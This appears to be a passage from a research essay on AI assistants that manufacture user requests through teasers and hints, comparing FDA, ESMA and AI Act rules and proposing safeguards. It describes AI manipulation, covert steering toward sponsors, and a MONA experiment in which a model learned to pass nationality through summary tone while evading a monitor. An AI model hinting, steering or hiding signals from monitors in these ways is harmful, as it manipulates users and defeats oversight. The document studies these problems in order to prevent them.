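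EU law gives crypto firms slightly more freedom. A firm that a client approaches may also offer crypto-assets "of the same type" as the one requested, but MiCA expressly excludes marketing "new types" to that client (Springlex, 2023, an online copy of the regulation). ESMA interprets "type" narrowly. It treats two assets as different types if they run on different technology or if only one of them is easy to sell. If a client asks for a token whose value is tied to other assets, the firm can't also offer meme coins. It also can't respond to a request for one service by offering a bundle of several.

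Under a rule based on types, an AI system asked about one brand of vitamin D could mention another brand without penalty, but not a sleeping pill. Users may prefer this to an answer about a single brand. But someone would have to decide which subjects belong together, and a company with something to sell would prefer broad categories. ESMA requires categories "granular enough" to prevent circumvention.

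### How long a request or a prompt lasts

According to ESMA, a client's request for a crypto-asset allows a firm to make further offers only for a short time. The firm may offer similar assets when the client first makes contact, but it may not make another offer a month later, even of the same asset. In one of ESMA's examples, a client installs a firm's app to make one purchase. Two months later, the app sends a notification about a temporary promotion and encourages more trading. ESMA regards the notification as solicitation, even though the client originally approached the firm.

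The same limit would suit an assistant that remembers its users. If Ana asks about vitamins in January, her question shouldn't exempt the assistant from a penalty for praising a brand in March. ESMA's approach also supports giving standing instructions an expiry date.

The regulators give less guidance on how long a prompt's effect lasts. FDA sets no time limit and treats a request as solicited if it results from something the company did, so a hint could in principle make a question asked years later count as solicited, if anyone could show the connection. ESMA tells authorities to consider all the facts and circumstances. Neither gives a method for deciding whether a doctor who heard a promotional talk in spring and wrote to the company in autumn did so because of the talk. A causal rule with no time limit is sound in theory, but regulators have to guess more as the prompt gets older.

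### When nobody has to ask

FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) also describes conditions under which companies may volunteer information about unapproved uses to health professionals who treat individual patients. If a message follows the guidance's recommendations on the quality of the evidence and how to present it, FDA does not intend to treat the message alone as evidence of a new intended use. As of March 2026, however, FDA still marked the guidance "not for current implementation" because the White House budget office had not yet ruled on the information that the guidance asks companies to provide.

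FDA's approach is close to the view that only the quality of influence matters. A company may share published studies if they are scientifically sound, and it must disclose their limitations and any sound studies that reached conflicting conclusions. It may add its own presentation, but FDA's protection doesn't cover presentations with celebrity endorsements, gifts, jingles or emotional appeals unrelated to the science. FDA's examples of these appeals include a picture of a sunrise and "a basket of puppies". FDA doesn't rely on doctors' expertise to protect them, because it cites research showing that marketing techniques influence even highly educated medical professionals.

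FDA also explains why citing a published source isn't enough. Doctors once widely believed that suppressing minor irregular heartbeats after a heart attack would help patients survive, and published sources recommended it. A controlled trial then found that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them were about two and a half times as likely to die. A company that sent doctors one of the older publications would be giving dangerous advice, even though the source was real. A rule that exempted any reason an AI system could support with a citation would allow the same problem, unless the system also had to take later evidence into account.

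The two FDA documents differ slightly on where informing people ends and making them curious begins. Under the 2011 draft, if a company hints at a new use, the questions that follow don't count as unsolicited. Under the 2025 guidance, a company may post a short notice of new trial results for a disease on a platform with a character limit, as long as the notice links to the full material and doesn't name the product. Readers who click are responding to a teaser, but FDA's standards apply to the linked material whether or not anyone asked for it. This makes teasers much less useful for disguising a company's influence as an answer to a request.

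FDA limits this freedom to an audience of professionals, who can presumably judge a study better than most patients. That is a reason to be cautious about giving an AI system the same freedom with the public. But the man with the gas leak does not need to evaluate a clinical trial, so this concern does not apply to short warnings about obvious dangers.

### Rules written for AI

The EU's AI Act applies the same test for manipulation whether the user asked for information or the AI volunteered it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that Article 5 prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause significant harm or are likely to. In its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the European Commission likewise distinguished manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about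 its aims and respects people's freedom to decide.

Recital 29 of the Act, which explains how to read the ban, does mention consent. The ban doesn't cover lawful medical treatment, such as psychological treatment for a mental illness, when the practitioner follows the applicable law and medical standards, which include, for example, getting the patient's explicit consent. Consent is therefore part of a wider system of professional rules. A user who told a chatbot to do whatever it took to make her finish her thesis would have consented, but nobody would be supervising what the chatbot did.

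OpenAI has written its own rules in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The 2025 versions forbid the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by concealing relevant facts. This rule still applies when a user asks a question, so a slanted answer would break it. But the rule against misleading users is a default that a user can override with explicit instructions. The assistant may therefore state a falsehood if the user asks for one, which goes further than either FDA or ESMA would.

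Under the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should share relevant information without being asked, unless other considerations outweigh doing so. By this standard, the system should tell Ana about a dangerous interaction even if she doesn't ask. On divisive political issues, however, Claude should generally not volunteer its opinions. Anthropic also forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or bypasses people's reasoning, and it treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This warning sign resembles Colburn's test for covert influence and applies whether or not the user requested the influence. Users can still ask for a persuasive essay, because Claude would not be sincerely asserting what the essay says.

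Both companies therefore treat some requests as permission for a particular kind of writing, but neither treats a question as general permission to influence the person who asked it. Neither has an equivalent of the FDA's rule that a request doesn't count if the company prompted it. A hint meant to benefit a sponsor might break the rules against steering or manipulation, but if it didn't, the answer to the question it prompted would look like any other answer. These documents also describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model may not always comply.

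Measuring compliance would require a test that records how a subject came up, and Google DeepMind's main published test of manipulation doesn't record this. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, then either talked to the model for at least five turns or read cards with one-sided information. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or moving money into a risky fund. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

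In the policy studies, 30.3 per cent of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when the researchers had asked it to use them, and 8.8 per cent when they had not. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but neither was significantly more persuasive than the other. This matches the finding in *The Hidden Puppet Master* that detected tactics are a poor predictor of how far beliefs move.

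The researchers measured changes in belief, willingness to act and eight manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and false urgency. None of these measures tracks who raised a subject. The researchers assigned the policy topics themselves, while participants in the health studies chose between sleep, digestion and inflammation. We can't tell from comparing the two groups whether choosing a topic protects people, because the subjects and tasks also differed. An assistant that kept adding honest arguments for vegetarianism to its answers about pills would do well on the tactics measure, since it would use none of the eight.

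Someone could use the transcripts to label each new subject by whether the participant or the model introduced it, then check whether beliefs moved more on the subjects the model introduced. This still would not test manufactured requests, because the model would need to have a goal on a subject the participant hadn't come to discuss.

### Where the comparison with AI weakens

Drug companies and investment firms usually prompt people to ask questions in one place and answer them in another. A sign at an exhibition, a promotional email or a sponsored dinner is separate from the letter that answers a doctor's question, and an investigator can compare them. FDA's 2025 guidance relies heavily on this kind of separation. It recommends that companies use separate web pages and emails to promote approved uses and to share scientific material about unapproved ones, and it strongly recommends that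 they divide their conference booths.

A single sentence from an AI system can both tell Ana that her medicines interact and hint that there is more to know. The designer can't separate the two by assigning the answer to a medical department and the hint to a marketing department.

AI systems are easier to regulate in one respect, because the company that runs an assistant can keep every word of a conversation. Nobody records what a sales representative says to a doctor over lunch. But almost nobody except the company and the user sees the assistant's conversations. Many of ESMA's methods work because advertising is public. A regulator in Belgium can search for a crypto firm's advertisements as easily as a client can, whereas a hint in a private conversation reaches only one person. Complaints would still help if users noticed the steering, but most people whom chatbots steered towards unlabelled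 sponsored books did not notice it.

FDA's phrase "prompted in any way" is also much harder to apply to conversations with AI. A doctor who writes to a drug company may send one letter and receive one reply, but in a conversation each answer helps produce the next question, often for good reasons. If the system tells Ana that the interaction is worse for people with kidney disease, she may ask how to find out whether she has it. She would not have asked without that answer, so on a literal reading the system prompted her question. FDA asks companies to record follow-up questions but doesn't say whether the company's own answer makes them solicited. Under FDA's rule, this problem would come up constantly with AI because users so often ask follow-up questions.

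## Safeguards against manufactured requests

A designer could estimate how much the system contributed to each request and shrink the exemption accordingly, rather than treating every request as either prompted or genuine. Other safeguards remove the system's incentive to produce requests.

### Charging for a share of the request

One rule would apply part of the ordinary penalty to a requested belief change, in proportion to the system's share in the request. This is an illustration and not a published proposal:

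share = (chance of asking as things went − chance of asking under a neutral system) / chance of asking as things went

A neutral system is an assistant that answers equally well but has nothing to gain from what users ask next. In the vitamin example, 60 per cent of users asked about the brand after the hint, and 5 per cent would have asked without it. The share is (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.60 = 0.92. The answer moves Ana's belief by 1.99 nats, so with λ at 1 the charge on it is 1.83. The expected scores are now:

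- **Hinting:** 0.60 × (1 − 1.83) − 0.10 = −0.60
- **Waiting:** 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

In general, hinting beats waiting only if

(q − p) × (G − λD) > λh

where D is the size of the belief change the answer causes and the other letters mean what they did before: q and p are the chances of asking with and without the hint, G is the system's gain, and h is the size of the hint. Under a full exemption, D did not appear in this condition. Now each extra question the hint produces costs as much, on average, as persuading someone who never asked.

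The charge is therefore only as strong as the ordinary penalty. If the system gained 3 from Ana's trust instead of 1, hinting would score 0.60 and waiting 0.15. But praising the brand unasked would score 1.01, so the ordinary penalty would fail to deter unrequested praise, which is a bigger problem for the designer than laundering.

Comparing the system with a neutral assistant rather than a silent one matters. If the comparison were with silence, a pharmacist's question about what else Ana takes would count as manufacturing her question about interactions. A system with information about a dangerous interaction would score −0.99 for telling her and −0.60 for hinting, so it would do neither. The scoring would also favor answers that invite no follow-up. A neutral assistant would also ask what else she takes, and its answers would lead to many of the same follow-up questions, so the share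 for these questions is close to zero.

The penalty does nothing about questions the system discourages. If the system talks Ana out of asking whether she needs vitamins at all, there is no answer to penalize.

### Estimating what the user would have asked

Nobody can observe what Ana would have asked without the hint, but the designer can estimate what share of requests across users are due to hints. To do this, the designer gives a random selection of users a neutral version of the assistant and compares how often each group asks. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the excess risk ratio, to estimate how much of a disease among exposed people is due to the exposure.

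Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out when this ratio also gives the probability that the exposure was *necessary* in a particular case. For Ana, that is the probability that she would not have asked without the hint, given that she saw it and did ask. The ratio equals this probability if nothing else affects both who gets hints and who asks, and if the hint never discourages anyone from asking. If it discourages some people, the ratio is only a lower bound.

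This hardly matters for the vitamins, because the probability must lie between 0.92 and 1. It matters much more when half of users would ask without the hint and the hint raises the proportion who ask to 60 per cent. The share is then 0.17, but the probability that the hint was necessary could be anything from 0.17 to 0.83. At the upper end, the hint causes 50 per cent of all users to ask and stops another 40 per cent who would have asked without it.

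Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, extend this analysis to behaviour that is partly random, as asking a question may well be. They prove that randomness alone leaves the range just as wide. The range can be narrowed by making assumptions about the randomness, such as that no hidden trait makes anyone certain to ask or certain not to. If users had no relevant hidden differences, the probability in this example would be exactly 0.5.

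A penalty depends on how many extra questions the hints produce, which a randomised comparison measures directly, so it can mostly work without this number. But the share of extra questions can be near zero even when the system has replaced sceptical askers with enthusiastic ones.

Without random assignment, the estimate can be badly wrong, because an efficient system won't give hints to people who are about to ask anyway. Suppose 60 per cent of users who get a hint ask about the brand, as do 30 per cent of those who don't. The hints then appear to have caused a 0.50 share of the hinted users' requests. If only 1 per cent of the hinted users would have asked without the hint, the true share is 0.98.

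Averaging over users causes a similar error if the system targets a minority, as Williams and Carroll's models did. If a system hints only to the 2 per cent of users most likely to respond, the overall rate of asking rises from 5 to 6.1 per cent, so the share of requests caused by hints is 0.18. If the designer applies that share to every answer, a conversation with a hint scores 0.28 and one without scores 0.03, so training will reinforce hinting. The designer would need a separate share for each kind of user, including kinds that only the system has learned to recognise.

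The length of the comparison matters too. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that the usual formulas miss cases of disease that an exposure only brings forward, such as asthma that a worker would eventually have developed without a workplace allergen. A two-month comparison would likewise miss the effect of a hint that makes Ana ask today instead of next month, even though she might have read an independent review before asking if she had waited.

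If several remarks led to one question, the designer must also divide the penalty among them. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) solves a related problem in a simulated hospital, where a clinician and an AI system treat a patient together. In one case the treatment failed, and overriding the AI's advice at one step would probably have made it succeed. The method attributes 45.6 per cent of the override's effect to what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition. It then uses the Shapley value to divide the first part between the clinician and the AI, averaging each one's contribution over every order in which they could be added.

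A designer could treat remarks the same way. If either of two remarks alone would raise the chance that the user asks from 5 to 30 per cent, and both together would raise it to 60, each is responsible for half of the 55-point rise. But Triantafyllou and colleagues' method requires a complete causal model of the situation and an assumption about its hidden randomness that observations can't confirm. A simulator can supply the model, but somebody would have to build one for real conversations.

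### Removing the incentive to produce questions

A designer could avoid most of this accounting if the system had no incentive to change what users ask for. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a general method for removing such incentives. They call part of the world *delicate* if a suitable reward for it is hard to write and deliberately changing it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

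A system has an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it would help the system score higher. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the system's action, through that thing, to the system's reward. The method cuts this chain in the scoring, without changing the actual causes and effects. It scores each action by the reward it would bring if the delicate state had developed as it would have under some default action.

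Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the robot can push them into the river. An ordinary robot pushes them and collects 10. The new method treats the person's position as delicate and scores every plan as if they were still on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way. If the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the robot does take the short path, so it can respond to changes in the delicate state without an incentive to cause them.

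For an AI assistant, the delicate state could be the user's future questions. When scoring the hint about vitamins, the designer keeps Ana's chance of asking at 5 per cent, as it would be with a neutral system. If she does ask, the system answers as usual. The table compares expected scores under three rules, for a system that gains either 1 or 3 from her trust in the brand.

| Rule | Gain of 1: wait | Gain of 1: hint | Gain of 3: wait | Gain of 3: hint |
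|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 1.70 |
| Charge for the share | 0.05 | −0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Future questions as delicate state | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Under the last rule, hinting scores 0.10 less than waiting, however much the system could gain, unless the hint changes none of Ana's beliefs. In that case the two score the same, so the system would have no incentive either way. The rule covers only influence that passes through her questions, so the designer would still need to apply the ordinary penalty to praise she did not ask for.

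Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in the news simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They tried three assumptions about how preferences would develop by default: as they would under random recommendations, according to a simple rule for how tastes develop, or not at all. All three slowed preference drift compared with ordinary training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. Context swapping, Krueger and colleagues' remedy, slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommender more accurate and accurate recommendations change people faster in this simulation.

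### Where the default course misleads

Some drift occurred even when the recommender chose articles at random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning that influence without a motive rarely harms it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand pressure from many sources.

Curiosity is probably less stable. People ask about what they have just read, so an assistant that mentions vitamins for any reason will prompt questions about vitamins. That is less worrying when nobody stands to gain from the choice of subject. But an assistant might learn the habit of ending on a teaser from its training text, and removing the incentive would not remove that habit.

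Measuring the effect of a hint is harder. To score a hint, the designer must know how the conversation would go if the system hinted but Ana still asked what she would have asked without the hint. No experiment can produce that conversation, because a user who has read the hint responds to it. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step. A designer can calculate them in a simulation, but the result depends on how realistic the simulated users are. The system can at least read a user's questions, which it can't do with beliefs.

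Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, show how a simulation could go wrong. In their example, a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, overrates the mace and buys one. Watching the opponent also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. Suppose the designer tells the system to predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the mace had not changed. The change in opinion and the new skill always occur together in the system's data, so the system may attribute the purchase to the skill and keep arranging the same matches.

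A hint could have a similar double effect on Ana, making her both ask about vitamins and talk about feeling tired. A system that ignored the change in her questions might attribute its gains to the talk of tiredness and keep hinting. In the discussion below Armstrong and Gorman's article, researchers who had developed this kind of incentive analysis agreed that a system with no incentive to influence something can still influence it as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the danger is greater than that, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose.

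The forecast of the user's behaviour can also bring the incentive back. *Discovering Agents* (2022) questions an earlier proposal to reward a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and extends this doubt to work on path-specific objectives. Whether the incentive disappears depends on how the designer obtained the model. If a forecast of Ana's questions came from the logs of an assistant that hinted, it would count the hinted questions as ones she would have asked anyway.

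Ashton and Franklin also criticize path-specific objectives, which, like preference penalties, ignore whether people welcome a change. They argue that causal analysis alone can't determine this. Someone learning about wine may want an assistant to make her curious about things she has never heard of. Path-specific objectives would give the assistant no credit for doing that or for the pharmacist's question.

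### Rewarding one reply at a time

A simpler way to cut the link between a hint and its payoff is to reward the system only for its current reply. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) adds an approval score from an overseer, who must predict how useful the reply is likely to be later without using what actually happened. The overseer can still approve of asking Ana what else she takes, because it is easy to see why that would help.

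In one experiment, a language model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary while almost never triggering the monitor. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's with suspicion. The model did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

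A hint works in much the same way. It looks innocent but sets up a gain at the next step, so checking the hint alone reveals nothing wrong.

The result depended on where the approval came from. The hidden signals returned when the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval score. A company would probably bring hints back the same way if it approved remarks based on whether users then asked more questions.

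Farquhar, Varma and colleagues say that MONA does not stop misbehaviour that earns reward within a single step, such as telling users what they want to hear. A slanted answer also earns its reward at once, so the designer would still need the separate penalty for slant. Systems trained with MONA also miss good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, so the researchers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose misbehaviour developers could still mostly detect and correct. That advice applies less strongly to preventing hints, because an assistant loses little if it never learns a subtle way to make people curious.

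### A separate system for suggested questions

Suggested questions are easier to isolate than remarks inside an answer. According to *From Clicks to Preference* (2025), users often rely on suggested questions to navigate complex conversations with assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A designer could have a separate model write these questions, one that is not rewarded for the answers and is given no information about sponsors.

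*Quality Over Clicks* (2026), a paper on online shopping, includes instructions for a model to write three short options from the user's perspective. The model must narrow the scope if the user's intention is broad, and broaden it with "complementary, alternative, or exploratory questions" if the intention is already specific. These instructions are reasonable, but they mean that a shopper who asks about one product will see questions about others, which is what a sponsor would pay for.

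Using a separate model to suggest questions fails as a safeguard if that model has an incentive of its own. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (2025) describes a suggestion model guided by click-through rates, or how often people click on its suggestions. Clicks reward suggestions that make people curious, so "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" would score very well. It would be better to train the model on whether users, after reading the answer, thought the question was worth asking. The company must also avoid tuning the two models together on revenue, because the suggestion model could then learn to produce questions whose answers bring in money.

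A separate suggestion model works best alongside training on one reply at a time, because the answering model can still include hints in its replies.

### Logs and limits

A log makes the other safeguards easier to enforce. For each question, it should record whether the user typed it, clicked on it or accepted an offer, and when the system last mentioned the subject, including in earlier conversations. Labels can also show users which questions the system wrote, though labels had little effect on people's choices in the experiments with sponsored books.

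Such a log could hold months of private conversations about someone's health. The company could delete the text and keep only subjects and dates, but the log's reliability would then depend on who assigns the subjects. If the assistant assigned them, a remark about tiredness might never be listed under vitamins.

A designer could also limit how far the system may move people's beliefs, even when they ask for the change. Carroll and colleagues propose a region of "safe shifts" for recommenders, such as the changes users would undergo without the system's interference. A similar rule for an AI's answers would exempt requested changes up to a limit and penalise anything beyond it.

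A single limit for each user would work badly. If Ana had 3 nats a month, a question about the vitamin brand would use 1.99, and the remaining 1.01 would not be enough for the answer about her medicines. Separate limits for each subject would avoid this, but a user who started almost certain that her medicines were safe would need 4.18 nats for one true answer.

Limiting the total effect on all users makes more sense. If their opinion of a sponsor's brand rises much further than it does among people using a neutral version, the designer can penalise the excess, even if each answer looked acceptable by itself. This would catch a system that nudges many people slightly, which a check on single conversations could easily miss. Below the limit, though, the system could still influence people without penalty.

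### Users who don't know what to ask

Forbidding the system to prompt requests would be the easiest way to prevent manufactured ones, but people often need prompting. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when given the full details. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half, to the level of people without AI. Much of the gap arose because users struggled to supply the necessary details.

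Sayres and colleagues at Google built an assistant that asks about the user's situation during the conversation. In a randomised study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with both this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, without knowing which was which. They preferred the one that asked questions, rating it more helpful and better tailored to them. The study did not measure whether they reached the right conclusions.

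The assistant's screen had two columns, with the conversation and the assistant's questions on the left and its best answer so far on the right. This layout would make teasers less useful, because the assistant couldn't easily hold back what it already knew to prompt the user to ask another question. Ana would see that her medicines interact, and how severely, while the assistant asked about her kidneys. A designer who required this layout could let the assistant ask many questions without giving it much opportunity to manufacture requests.

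A safeguard should also treat asking for details differently from suggesting subjects. If the delicate state were everything the user says next, the system would have no reason to ask about her weight before working out a dose. It would still have a reason to ask if the delicate state covered only the subjects she raises. Clarifying questions can steer someone too, as the restaurant example showed, so the designer would still have to compare the final recommendation with a neutral answer to the original question.

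### A partial discount

The designer could also reduce the penalty for requested belief changes instead of exempting them fully. With the vitamin numbers, applying at least 41 per cent of the ordinary penalty makes hinting score no better than waiting. Ana's question about her medicines remains worth answering as long as the rate is below 50 per cent. At 45 per cent, the AI would therefore have no incentive to hint but would still answer Ana.

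This only just works, and not for everyone. A user who starts at 0.01 instead of 0.10 gets an answer only if the rate is below 24 per cent, so the discount doesn't work for the people who are most mistaken. If hinting has no downside for the system, the rate needed to stop it rises to 50 per cent, and at that rate Ana gets no answer either. A uniform discount can't separate genuine requests from manufactured ones because it applies the same rate to both.

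A discount that depends on who raised the subject works better. The designer could fully exempt questions on subjects the system has not raised, and apply 40 per cent of the penalty when it has. Hinting about vitamins would score 0.02 and waiting 0.05. Ana could still get an answer about her medicines if the system had suggested the question. A badly mistaken user could get an answer only by asking unprompted, so the system would need to be free to tell her about serious dangers outright.

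These rates are much cruder than the share of the request, but they can be applied without estimating what a user would otherwise have asked. They need only a reliable record of what the system has already mentioned. The remaining weakness is that a question prompted by a hint would earn the full exemption if the record failed to connect the two.
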